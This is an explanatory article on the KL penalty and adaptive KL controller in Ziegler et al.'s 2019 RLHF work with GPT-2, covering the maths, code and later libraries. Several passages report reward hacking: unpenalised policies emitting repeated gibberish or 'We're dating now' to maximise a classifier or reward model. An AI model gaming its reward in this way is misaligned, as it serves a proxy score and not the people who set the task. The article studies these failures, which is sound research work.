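# The KL penalty and adaptive KL controller in Ziegler et al. (2019)

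## What is the KL penalty, and why did the 2019 work use it?

The KL penalty is an amount that developers subtract from the reward when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. It grows as the model comes to favor text that its starting version would rarely have written. KL stands for Kullback and Leibler, the mathematicians who introduced the measure of divergence that the penalty uses. Developers mostly use the penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs, a second network learns to predict their judgments, and the model trains to score well on those predictions. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the KL penalty as the most popular restraint on such training as of 2026.

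In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon, Jeffrey Wu, Tom Brown, Alec Radford, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving applied the penalty to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year. Ziegler and Stiennon were equal first authors. Ziegler spent three years at OpenAI building RLHF and GPT-3, according to *Daniel Ziegler*, his staff profile at METR, the AI evaluation group he later joined. Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he and Radford tried an earlier prototype on an older kind of network in mid-2017 and did not find it promising enough to scale up. Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first RLHF project in 2019.

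### Training on human choices

GPT-2 writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The team used a version with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and gave it four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model continued an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus, a collection of books, with 24 tokens that were meant to be either happy or vividly descriptive. In the two summarization tasks, it condensed either news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail or posts from Reddit.

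The policy, written π, is the copy of the model that training changes. The reference model, written ρ, is a frozen copy of the starting point. For the style tasks, the starting point was GPT-2 after further training on BookCorpus, so "natural language" in those tasks meant the prose of books.

Labelers from the company Scale AI saw an input with four possible outputs and picked the best. The team had tried asking for ratings from 1 to 10, but people found it hard to rate consistently. The team used the labelers' choices to train a reward model, r, a network that reads an input and an output and returns a single number. Training adjusted r so that its numbers would predict the labelers' picks. For example, if r scores four outputs at 2, 1, 0 and 0, it predicts a 61% chance that a person will choose the first. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that about 5,000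 choices were enough for each style task, while the main summarization models used 60,000.

The last stage trained the policy against the reward model with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy generates a batch of outputs, r scores them, and PPO raises the probability of outputs that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. PPO also removes the incentive to move the policy beyond a certain distance in a single update. That distance is measured from the policy just before the update, so many small updates over a run of two million outputs can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty instead penalizes the policy's distance from where it started training.

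### Measuring drift and charging for it

KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's:

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / ρ(y)]

Suppose a model can produce only two outputs, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37. The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural. Two identical models have a divergence of zero.

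KL is not formally a distance, as Lambert points out, although people often call it one. Swapping the two models in the example changes the result to 0.51. The order that Ziegler's team chose is practical because it needs only samples from the policy, which PPO generates anyway. It also makes the penalty largest where the policy gives high probability to text that the reference model gives very low probability.

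Ziegler and colleagues built the penalty into the reward itself. In place of r, PPO maximized

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the input, such as a news article, and y is the output, such as a summary. The terms π(y|x) and ρ(y|x) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to that whole output. The KL coefficient β, which the team either fixed or varied during training, is the reward subtracted per nat of drift. The team had scaled r to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference model's outputs, so β measures this penalty in standard deviations of the original reward. On the CNN and Daily Mail task, β was 0.1, so an output that the policy was about 22,000 times as likely to write as the reference model (10 nats) lost one standard deviation of reward.

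When the policy is less likely than the reference model to write an output, the penalty for that output is negative and adds slightly to the reward. Averaged over everything the policy writes, the penalty is β times the KL divergence, which is never negative. The log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so a program can apply the penalty at each token and add the reward model's score at the end. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes this as the usual arrangement.

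The new reward has a best possible policy that one can write down exactly:

π_opt(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) e^(r(x,y)/β)

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that rises with the reward. Suppose output A from the earlier example gets a reward of 1 and output B gets 0. Without a penalty, the best policy always writes A. With β at about 0.455, the best policy writes A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, as in the earlier example. Its average reward is 0.9 and its KL penalty is 0.17, for a net of 0.73. Always writing A would give a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.32, for a net of 0.68, and staying at the reference model would give a net of 0.5.

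Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue from this formula that maximizing reward alone must collapse the model into a degenerate distribution. With the penalty, training becomes a way of updating a prior belief, where the reference model is the prior and the reward is the evidence. They therefore see the penalty as defining what the finished model should be, not just as a fix for reinforcement learning.

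### Earlier work on KL-control

The team credits the penalty to two papers led by Natasha Jaques. Both draw on KL-control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward but is penalized for departing from some prior behavior. Earlier KL-control algorithms often used the agent's own previous policy or a uniform distribution as the prior. In *Sequence Tutor* (2016), Jaques, Gu and colleagues instead used a frozen copy of a network already trained on data.

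In their main experiment, a network learned to predict the next note from 30,000 songs, but its melodies wandered, and 63% of its notes fell in stretches of excessive repetition. The researchers wrote a reward from rules of melodic composition, such as staying in key and resolving leaps, and trained the network on that reward minus the divergence from the frozen copy. They did not trust the rules to capture good music, so they wanted the network to stay close to what it had learned from the songs. When they trained a network on the rules alone, the frozen copy gave its notes an average log-probability of −3.65, which is a probability of about 1 in 38. The network had 38 options for each note, so by the standard of the original songs it might as well have been choosing at random. The versions that took account of the frozen copy stayed closer to the data and nearly eliminated the repetition,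 and listeners preferred their melodies to the original network's.

In the second paper, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) applied the method to conversation. They trained chatbots on rewards drawn from recorded chats, including the user's sentiment, the length of the conversation and whether the bot asked questions. A bot trained without the penalty asked a question every turn and filled each reply to the 30-token maximum, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" Bots trained with the penalty wrote plausible sentences and became more cheerful and polite. Crowdworkers rated the unpenalized bot's fluency at 2.36 on a seven-point scale, and the penalized bots' at between 3.24 and 3.73. The penalty mostly prevented damage in that study, since the reinforcement-trained bots drew better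 reactions from users than the chatbot from which training had started, but no better ratings for quality.

### What the penalty was for

Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for the KL penalty: it acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy where the reward model is valid, and in the style tasks it is part of the task definition.

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over different outputs. The negative of log(π/ρ) is log ρ − log π, and the average of −log π over the policy's outputs is the policy's entropy. So the penalty rewards the policy for variety and, separately, for writing outputs to which the reference model assigns high probability. Jaques and colleagues had split the term in the same way for their chatbots. The OpenAI team's follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), explains that the reward for variety encourages the policy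 to explore and deters it from collapsing to a single mode, meaning one type of answer.

The KL penalty helps keep the reward model's scores valid. In the simplest version of the method, labelers compared only outputs from the reference model, so the reward model learned to rank that sort of text, and its scores for anything very different are guesses. Training the policy to raise its score will push it toward such text, and the scores mean less the more the policy changes. One remedy is to keep collecting human choices on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model, which the team did for summarization. The penalty limits the problem by discouraging the policy from producing text unlike what labelers have already compared.

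The third purpose, keeping continuations coherent and on topic, applied only to the style tasks. For sentiment, the team told labelers to "Choose the most positive and happy continuation" and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative. For descriptiveness, labelers were to count vivid physical details. Neither set of instructions covered whether the continuation followed from the excerpt or made sense. Labelers also learned from about 50 worked examples, not just the written instructions, but the team says it relied on the KL term for coherence and topicality. The summarization instructions, by contrast, did require accuracy and summaries that made sense on their own.

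The team trained a policy without the KL penalty on a mock version of the happiness task, in which a classifier trained on Amazon reviews replaced the human labelers. The reward was the classifier's estimate of the log odds that a text was positive. The policy responded to three unrelated excerpts, twice each, with the same string between exclamation marks: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Its mean reward was around +8.0, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of positive sentiment according to the classifier.

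A second run had no KL penalty but added an entropy bonus with a target of 30 nats. Over 24 tokens, that is about as much randomness as choosing evenly among three or four tokens at every step. The outputs now differed from one another, but they were still gibberish, full of "Love this ride instantly" and stray syllables. Their average reward was also about +8.0. The failure is clear, although the evidence is only a handful of printed samples, and the reward came from a classifier rather than being learned from human choices.

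An entropy bonus could not have replaced the KL penalty, because it contains only the penalty's −log π term and leaves out the reference model. A policy that picks evenly among ten trillion nonsense strings has an entropy of about 30 nats, so it earns a large bonus. If the reference model gives each of those strings a log-probability of −200, the KL divergence is 200 − 30, or 170 nats, and the penalty would be enormous. The KL penalty reduces to an entropy bonus only when the reference model assigns every string of tokens the same probability, and such a model contains no knowledge of English. Variety was one of the things the team needed, but an entropy bonus would mostly reward varied nonsense, since nonsense strings far outnumber sentences.

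### A reversed reward

An accident during the project showed the separate effects of the two parts of the penalized reward. A code change introduced a bug whose net effect was to reverse the reward while preserving the pull towards natural language. The policy was therefore trained to write fluent text that labelers would dislike as much as possible. Because the instructions told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon produced nothing else, however innocent the excerpt it had to continue. The team was asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when it had finished. Ziegler and colleagues remark that the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output", and suggest that any labeler should be able to halt a run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

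A reversed reward on its own would usually have produced incoherent text, but here the KL penalty kept the text fluent. Only r reflects which fluent text people want. In the two-output example, if the reward is reversed so that B scores higher than A, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.1 and B a probability of 0.9. Its divergence from the reference model is still 0.37 nats, so an engineer who monitored only the KL would not have detected the reversal.

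This can matter even when the reward is not backwards. In a second experiment, Jaques and colleagues trained a network to write the chemical formulas of possible drugs and penalized it for diverging from a frozen copy. The share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but the average score for resemblance to real drugs fell from 0.678 to 0.417. The network had shifted to simple, carbon-rich molecules, which scored well on other parts of the reward. Carbon was already very common in the frozen copy's output, so the penalty gave the network little reason to avoid it. This was an early hint of the doubts researchers later raised about the penalty as a safeguard.

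## How did the adaptive KL controller set the size of the penalty?

When Ziegler and colleagues kept β fixed, runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. This made the runs hard to compare, because a policy that has moved further from the reference model can usually collect more reward. For some experiments, the team therefore chose a target KL in advance and used a feedback controller that adjusted β during training to reach it.

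### The update rule

After each batch of outputs, the controller compares the policy's measured KL with the target and computes an error:

e = clip((KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2)

The clip function replaces any value above 0.2 with 0.2 and any value below −0.2 with −0.2. The controller then changes β:

new β = β × (1 + 0.1e)

Suppose the target is 6 nats, β is 0.15 and the policy has reached 12 nats. The KL is 100% above target, which gives an error of 1 that the controller clips to 0.2. The controller then multiplies β by 1.02, raising the penalty per nat by 2%, to 0.153. At 6.6 nats the error would be 0.1 and β would rise by 1%. At 3 nats the controller would clip an error of −0.5 to −0.2 and lower β by 2%, to 0.147. The correction varies with the error only between 4.8 and 7.2 nats.

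Changes of 2% per update compound, so at the maximum rate β doubles in about 35 updates. A style run of two million outputs in batches of 1,024 had about 1,950 updates, which gave the controller time to move β far from a badly chosen starting value. It could not raise β quickly after a sudden jump in KL, because ten updates at the maximum rate increase β by only 22%.

Every run begins with the policy identical to the reference model, so the KL starts at zero and the controller lowers β until the KL reaches the target.

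The team calls the rule a "log-space proportional controller". A proportional controller makes corrections in proportion to the error. This one multiplies β by a factor, which is the same as adding to its logarithm, so β can never become negative and a given error produces the same percentage change whether β is 0.01 or 1. The corrections accumulate from one batch to the next, so β can settle only when the KL is at the target, apart from random variation between batches.

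### PPO's own adaptive penalty

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues had already proposed adjusting β automatically in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). They described this adaptive KL penalty as an alternative to PPO's better-known method, which clips the incentive to make large updates. They had found it hard to choose one value of β that worked across different problems, or even throughout a single run. Their rule doubles β if the KL is more than 1.5 times the target and halves it if the KL is below the target divided by 1.5.

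PPO's adaptive penalty measures the KL between the policy before and after an update. The targets in the PPO experiments ran from 0.003 to 0.03, hundreds of times smaller than those in Ziegler et al. (2019), because they covered a single update rather than the whole run. The PPO team tested the methods on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping scored up to 0.82, the adaptive penalty up to 0.74 and a fixed penalty up to 0.72. Ziegler et al. kept PPO's clipping alongside their own adaptive penalty.

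PPO's controller can also change β much faster, doubling it in one update where the 2019 controller needs about 35. Ziegler and colleagues do not explain their choice, but a plausible reason is how soon each controller can measure the effect of a new β. A new β affects the size of the next update, so PPO's controller gets immediate feedback. The distance from the reference model depends on every update so far and may take many more to respond. A controller that doubled β after every batch in the meantime would probably overshoot.

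### The rule in the released code

OpenAI released code for a smaller version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Instead of using the constant 0.1, the code divides the number of outputs in the batch by a setting called the horizon, which is 10,000. For the paper's style tasks, which used batches of 1,024 outputs, this gives 0.1024, close to the paper's 0.1.

The settings released with the code give a smaller factor, about 0.05. gwern (2019), in *Preference learning for ABC music generation*, published a patch that adapted the code to compose Irish folk tunes, and the lines it replaced show OpenAI's settings for the descriptiveness task. β started at 0.15 with a target of 6 nats, and training used one million outputs in batches of 512. With these settings, β moves half as fast per update as in the paper, but at the same rate per output, because the code scales each correction by the batch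 size. At the maximum rate, β doubles after about 35,000 outputs under both the paper's settings and the released ones.

*The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a post from the machine learning company Hugging Face, describes how its staff rebuilt OpenAI's code and matched the original learning curves on the style tasks. The post illustrates the penalty with a four-token text, "usually, he would", where "usually" is the input and the other three tokens are the output. The table below uses the post's log probabilities and its illustrative reward model score of 0.4 to calculate the rewards for β = 0.15.

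| Token | Log probability, reference model | Log probability, policy | Difference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −3.3213 | −3.6528 | −0.3315 | 0.050 |
| he | −4.9980 | −5.0406 | −0.0426 | 0.006 |
| would | −3.8690 | −3.2339 | 0.6351 | 0.4 − 0.095 = 0.305 |
| Total | | | 0.2610 | 0.361 |

Training has made the policy less likely to write the comma and "he", so those tokens get a small reward. It has made "would" more likely, so that token gets a penalty of 0.095. The code adds the score of 0.4 at the last token. It doesn't discount later rewards, so the total is 0.4 − 0.15 × 0.261, the same as if it had applied the penalty to the whole output at once.

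The post wrongly adds β times the difference to the reward, when the code has to subtract it. A second version of the post, on ICLR Blogposts, includes samples from a summarization run that confirm the subtraction. One summary had a score of −0.48, a log ratio of 11.37 nats and a total reward of −0.82. With the paper's β of 0.03 for that task, subtracting the penalty gives that total, while adding it would give −0.14. The post also wrongly says that the controller measures KL between the current policy and the previous one. PPO's own adaptive penalty does this, but the 2019 controller measures KL against the frozen reference model.

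The KL measurement is sensitive to implementation details such as temperature. The team ran GPT-2 at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even likelier, and the code scales the policy's probabilities by the same temperature. When Hugging Face left out this scaling in an informal test, KL rose faster than expected and performance fell.

KL also jumped in the reproduction, and the controller could not prevent it. The new code used a different software framework, whose version of Adam (the routine that turns PPO's feedback into changes to the model's parameters) made larger changes early in training. In one run on the sentiment task with GPT-2 XL, a larger model, KL reached 17.5 nats, almost three times the target of 6. The controller can raise β by only 1% or 2% per update, so it is better suited to bringing KL to the target by the end of a run than to keeping KL below a limit throughout.

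### Targets and coefficients

Ziegler and colleagues used the controller for the style tasks and a fixed β for summarization:

| Task | KL target | Fixed β |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptiveness | 6 nats | |
| Sentiment | 10 nats | |
| Mock sentiment (learning curves) | 8 nats | |
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | | 0.1 |
| Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | | 0.03 |

Hugging Face reports a target of 6 nats for both style tasks, but the paper gives 10 nats for sentiment. The difference may be because the paper's main experiments used the 774-million-parameter model, while the released code was for the smaller one.

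The mock sentiment experiment shows why the team wanted a common KL target. The team tested how many of the stand-in classifier's choices a reward model needed before training the policy on that model worked as well as training it on the classifier's own score. With between 20,000 and 60,000 choices, the results came close. The team ran five seeds for each setting, all with a target of 8 nats. If some settings had drifted to 12 nats, the extra reward from that drift could have been mistaken for a benefit of more data.

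The summarization experiments lacked this control. The team warns that training runs varied considerably and that the apparent advantage of collecting labels throughout training might be mostly noise. Differences in final KL may have contributed to that variation.

The KL target applies to the whole output, so its strictness depends on the output's length. A target of 6 nats over 24 tokens averages 0.25 nats per token, which means the tokens the policy samples are, on a geometric average, about 1.3 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model. For the folk tunes, gwern raised the target to 25 nats, but the outputs were 256 tokens long, so the target per token fell to about 0.1 nats.

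A fixed β sets the penalty per nat of drift from the reference model, but it doesn't determine how far the policy drifts. At β = 0.03, the penalty per nat was small. In another sample from the summarization run on ICLR Blogposts, the policy answered a long post about family troubles by repeating "We're dating now" over and over. The reward model scored this output 2.09, and the penalty subtracted only 0.58, even though the output was 19.45 nats from the reference model.

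### The best policy for each β

The factor e^(r/β) in the best policy depends on β. Suppose the reference model writes output A, which has reward 0, with probability 0.9, and output B, which has reward 1, with probability 0.1.

With β at 0.5, the factor for B is e², or about 7.4. B's weight becomes 0.74 against 0.9 for A, so the best policy writes B 45% of the time, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.41 nats. With β at 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The best policy then writes B more than 99.9% of the time, and the KL divergence is 2.30 nats. Lowering β moves the best policy steadily further from the reference model, so each achievable target corresponds to one value of β. A controller with a target of 1 nat would settle near β = 0.33, where the best policy writes B 69% of the time.

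*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof that this policy is the best one, and describes the result as already known in control as inference, a field that treats decision-making as a problem of probability. Let Z be the sum of ρ(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all outputs, the number by which one divides to make the new probabilities add up to 1. Writing out the KL divergence between any policy π and π_opt, then rearranging, gives:

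average reward − β KL(π, ρ) = β log Z − β KL(π, π_opt)

The left side is the training objective. On the right, β log Z is the same for every policy, and the last KL divergence is zero when π equals π_opt and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest at π_opt. In the example with β at 0.5, the best policy's reward after the penalty is β log Z, which is 0.25. Staying at the reference model yields 0.1, and always writing B yields −0.15 because the penalty exceeds the reward.

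In *Lecture 10*, Lambert calls the best policy a "reward-tilted reference". Korbak and colleagues interpret this policy in Bayesian terms, which they say separates two ways a run can fail. The reward and β may define a bad target, or training may not reach a good one. They concede that their account so far gives little guidance on choosing settings, which include β.

Ziegler and colleagues measured how close PPO came to the best policy on the mock sentiment task, where they knew the reward exactly. They sampled many continuations from the reference model and weighted each by e^(r/β) to estimate the highest reward possible at each level of KL. They plotted these estimates alongside the results of PPO runs. Reward rose with KL, but the text became less natural. After two million outputs, the number used in the main experiments, PPO still fell well short of the best possible reward at the same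 KL, though longer training largely closed the gap.

That gap helps explain why runs with different seeds finished at different KLs. For a given reward and β, there is only one best policy, which has one KL divergence from the reference model. If PPO always reached that policy, two runs with the same reward and β would finish at the same KL. Runs that stop before reaching it can finish at different KLs, depending on the path each took during training. The controller corrects the KL, but it cannot guarantee that the policy gets as much reward as is possible at that KL.

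### What a KL budget allows

Lambert describes the target as a KL budget that runs with different seeds share. One way to interpret such a budget is to ask how rare a behavior can be in the reference model if the policy is to produce it every time. Suppose a fraction p of the reference model's outputs have some property, such as a happy ending. A policy can always produce that property with the smallest KL divergence by keeping those outputs in their original proportions and dropping the rest. Each remaining output becomes 1/p times as likely as before, so the KL divergence is ln(1/p). In the example above, B had a probability of 0.1, so a policy that always writes B has a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats.

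The 6 nats for descriptiveness could let the policy always write something that the reference model writes once in 403 outputs. The 10 nats for sentiment could do the same for something that the reference model writes once in about 22,000. Ziegler et al. could not estimate the best policy at large KL divergences because the estimate relied on the reference model producing high-reward outputs by chance, and each additional nat makes those outputs about 2.7 times rarer.

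These budgets allowed a clear change of style. Labelers preferred the trained policy's continuations to the original model's for 88% of excerpts on the sentiment task and 86% on the descriptiveness task. One excerpt ended with three people approaching a senior constable at a police station counter. The sentiment policy's three printed continuations all carry on the scene plausibly, and someone smiles in each of them, which doesn't happen in any of the original model's three.

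The KL target applies to an average, so a policy can diverge from the reference model more on some outputs than on others. With a target of 6 nats, a policy could not always produce a behavior that the reference model shows once in 22,000 outputs, because its KL would be 10 nats. But it could produce that behavior about 66% of the time and write like the reference model otherwise. Its KL would then be 6 nats, and the controller would leave β unchanged.

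## How did the penalty and the controller pass into RLHF libraries?

OpenAI published the code for the 2019 paper in the lm-human-preferences repository. The controller is a class of about ten lines called AdaptiveKLController, and the developers of several later libraries adopted it. One of these libraries is TRL, Hugging Face's code for training language models by reinforcement learning. In the *PPO Trainer* documentation for TRL version 0.11.4, the developers credit OpenAI's follow-up work on summarization as their main inspiration. Hugging Face now lists the 2019 repository as a reference too.

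TRL version 0.11.4 turned the controller on by default, with an initial β of 0.2, a target of 6 nats, a horizon of 10,000 and batches of 128 outputs. The target and horizon match OpenAI's released settings for the descriptiveness task. If TRL's trainer scales each correction by the batch size, as OpenAI's code does, the scaling factor is 0.0128, about an eighth of the paper's 0.1. At the maximum rate, β would then take about 270 updates to double instead of 35, but it would still take about 35,000 outputs.

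The target of 6 nats is harder to reuse for other tasks because it applies to the whole reply, whatever its length. A developer who kept TRL's default while training a chatbot to write 300-token replies would have allowed only 0.02 nats per token, compared with 0.25 in OpenAI's style tasks.

### The controller in other libraries

TorchRL, a reinforcement learning library from the PyTorch project, has its own AdaptiveKLController. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.data.llm.utils* cites Ziegler and colleagues and links to OpenAI's file. To measure KL, however, TorchRL averages the log ratios over token positions, while OpenAI's code sums them over the whole output. A target of 6 in TorchRL would therefore permit 300 nats over an output of 50 new tokens, the library's default maximum.

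TorchRL also counts steps differently, using the number of batch averages collected since the last adjustment rather than the number of outputs. With one batch per adjustment and a horizon of 10,000, β could change by at most 0.002% per adjustment and would need about 35,000 adjustments to double. TorchRL makes users choose the target and horizon themselves, but anyone who copied OpenAI's values would have had an almost constant β and hardly any limit on drift.

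Two other libraries stay closer to the original. RL4LMs uses the paper's constant factor of 0.1 and adjusts β only if the user supplies a target. LightRFT uses the same formula as OpenAI's code. OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* also defines a fixed controller whose update function does nothing.

Some current libraries still offer adaptive control as an option. OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options* lists an initial coefficient, a target and a horizon, the three settings the controller needs. verl's *Config Explanation* lists both a fixed and an adaptive coefficient, with fixed as the default. The choice matters only if the user turns on the KL penalty in the reward, which is off by default. A separate option to add a KL term to the loss is also off by default, so training with the default settings uses no reference model.

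### Rebuilding the 2019 results

To check their 2023 reproduction, Hugging Face staff ran OpenAI's original code. It worked only on a machine with eight GPUs of one particular type, and they had to replace datasets that OpenAI had partly lost. Their own version used PyTorch instead of TensorFlow and matched the original's learning curves on the style tasks.

PyTorch's early updates were larger because it handles a small constant in Adam differently from TensorFlow. Adam divides each parameter's update by a measure of how large its recent gradients have been, plus the constant, which prevents division by almost zero. TensorFlow keeps the constant fixed throughout training. PyTorch in effect multiplies it by a factor that starts at about 0.03, with Adam's usual settings, and rises toward 1, so the divisor is smaller at first.

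The staff measured the effect by training on queries, outputs and rewards recorded from OpenAI's code. After two epochs, the approximate KL between the starting policy and the updated one was 0.0024 nats with PyTorch's Adam and 0.00037 with TensorFlow's. With PyTorch's Adam, PPO's clipping also took effect 4.4 times as often, and the largest increase in any token's probability was 81% instead of 23%. When the staff implemented TensorFlow's formula in PyTorch, the approximate KL fell to 0.00037.

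The staff had less success with summarization. A run took almost four days on a machine that cost $31 an hour, or nearly $3,000, and they did not attempt a full reproduction. In the run they describe, the reward rose, but the policy did not learn to pick out useful sentences and copy them, like the "smart copier" Ziegler and colleagues reported. The staff concluded that the policy had overfitted. The match on the style tasks is good evidence that the published code works as described, but this evidence does not cover the experiments with a fixed β.

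### How a penalty can become a bonus

KL divergence is never negative, but an estimate of it can be. The simplest estimate, known as k1, is the average of the log ratio log(π/ρ) over outputs sampled from the policy. In the earlier example, the policy writes A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, while the reference model gives each 0.5. Each A adds 0.59 to the total and each B subtracts 1.61. The long-run average is 0.37, but a batch with unusually many Bs can have a negative average, and the penalty then increases the reward.

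Chance errors of this kind average out over many batches, but a systematic error can arise when the program draws tokens from one distribution and scores them with another. Suppose a setting blocks the end-of-text token until an output reaches 50 tokens. At some point before then, the policy gives that token a probability of 90% and the reference model gives it 1%, while both models give the other tokens the same relative probabilities. The program has to pick one of the other tokens, and the policy gives each of them about a tenth of the reference model's probability, so the log ratio is −2.3 nats. With β at 0.2, the policy receives a bonus of 0.46, even though both models would choose that token with the same probability once the end-of-text token is blocked.

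The example code for TRL's old trainer avoids this mismatch by turning off the minimum length and sampling from the full distribution. An adaptive controller would make the problem worse, because it would lower β at the maximum rate whenever the KL estimate was negative.

Large early updates may also contribute. Hugging Face staff suggest, but did not test, that PyTorch's Adam can make the penalty so large that the policy learns mainly to reduce it and ends up with a negative KL.

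TRL's old trainer had other ways to calculate the penalty. One took the absolute value of each log ratio, so the penalty could never become a bonus, but this overstates the drift. In the example above, the average would be 0.69 instead of 0.37. Another calculated the exact KL at each position from the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, which takes far more memory.

### The k1 and k3 estimators

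The current TRL trainer offers k1, which is the default, and an alternative called k3:

k3 = ρ/π − 1 − log(ρ/π)

The logarithm of a positive number is never greater than the number minus 1, so k3 cannot be negative. The ratio ρ/π averages 1 over the policy's own outputs, so the extra term in k3, ρ/π − 1, averages zero, and k3 has the same long-run average as k1. The table compares k1 and k3 for two policies, with a reference model that gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each.

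| Policy's probabilities for A and B | Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | k1 | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.020 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | k3 | 0.016 | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 |

Near the reference model, k3 is much less noisy than k1. A single k1 value is about ten times the size of the true KL and may have the wrong sign, while both k3 values are close to 0.020. This advantage disappears as the policy moves away from the reference model. For the second policy, the standard deviation is 0.66 for k1 and 0.67 for k3, because k3 becomes large for outputs that the policy has made rare. The current edition of Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* repeats the claim that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator", which is too strong for a policy that has moved this far.

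k3 is always positive, but it can still be wrong if the outputs come from an older policy. Suppose the second policy is now in training, but the outputs come from an earlier version that wrote A and B equally often. Then k1 averages −0.51 and k3 averages 1.27, when the true KL is 0.37. The training of DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model from China, used a correction that multiplies each k3 value by the current policy's probability for the token divided by the older policy's. The multipliers here are 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B, which bring the k3 average back to 0.37. According to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a guide to reproducing published methods in TRL, the correction is on by default for runs that use a KL penalty.

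### The return to fixed coefficients

Hugging Face later rewrote TRL's PPO trainer and, as Lambert points out, removed the controller. The trainer is now classed as experimental and keeps β fixed at 0.05 by default. Swift, another training library, has the same default for PPO. Lambert gives the same fixed value for open-instruct, which applies the penalty in the loss instead of the reward. Hugging Face lists a β of 0.03 for RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO.

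Hugging Face does not explain why it removed the controller. One likely reason is that the rewrite follows a later reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work, and Ziegler and colleagues had used a fixed β for summarization. The fixed setting worked well enough when Hugging Face tested the new trainer on Reddit posts with a one-billion-parameter model. As judge, GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the model before reinforcement learning. A fixed β also keeps the best possible policy from changing during the run, as it does each time a controller adjusts β.

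Developers added other restraints. Lambert recounts that OpenAI kept training InstructGPT (2022) on ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning because its scores on public language benchmarks had fallen. Lambert describes most such additions as scaffolding that developers remove in the next generation of models.

### Reasoning models and smaller penalties

Developers lowered β much further when they began training models to reason about mathematics and code. These runs typically use verifiable rewards, which come from checking outputs against something such as a known answer or a test suite. Many use GRPO, a variant of PPO without a value network, which predicts the expected reward. GRPO instead generates several outputs for the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average.

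Hugging Face gives a β of 0.001 for two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and INTELLECT-2. This is a hundredth of the value in the 2019 news summarization runs, although R1's outputs could be up to 32,768 tokens long and so could accumulate far more drift. The setting is zero for DAPO, Dr. GRPO, GSPO and Lite PPO, which are later methods that modify GRPO or PPO. TRL's default for GRPO also appears to be zero, since Hugging Face's instructions for the DeepSeek-V3.2 correction are just to set β above zero.

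There is less reason for a penalty when the reward is verifiable, because a program that checks a final answer, unlike a reward model, applies the same test to unfamiliar text. Lambert considers verifiable rewards much less prone to overoptimization and says that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty to improve learning. Dropping it also saves computation, because training no longer requires running a frozen copy of the model on every output. For models above seven billion parameters, verl recommends moving that copy out of GPU memory when it is not in use.

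Without a penalty, the policy does not necessarily drift without limit. Lambert shows a GRPO run with β set to zero on OLMo 2, an open model with seven billion parameters. Over about a million outputs, the reward climbed while the KL from the reference model rose and then fluctuated, a pattern he calls healthy. He also cites research in which reinforcement learning tended to find solutions close to the original model even when the reward did not require it.

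Feedback control is still used in another form. Skywork-OR1, a family of reasoning models, was trained with an entropy bonus that has an adjustable coefficient. According to Hugging Face, the coefficient rises by a fixed step when the policy's entropy is at or below a target and falls by the same step otherwise. This controller resembles the 2019 one, but it keeps the policy's outputs varied without tying them to a reference model.

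### Drift from the sampling policy

By 2026, some developers had also dropped the reference penalty for models that use tools over many turns. According to Lambert, the GLM-5 team removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and Moonshot AI's recipe for Kimi K3 has neither a KL penalty nor a reference model. Lambert and his colleagues tested a small KL term in TMax, their recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. It made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero in the final recipe.

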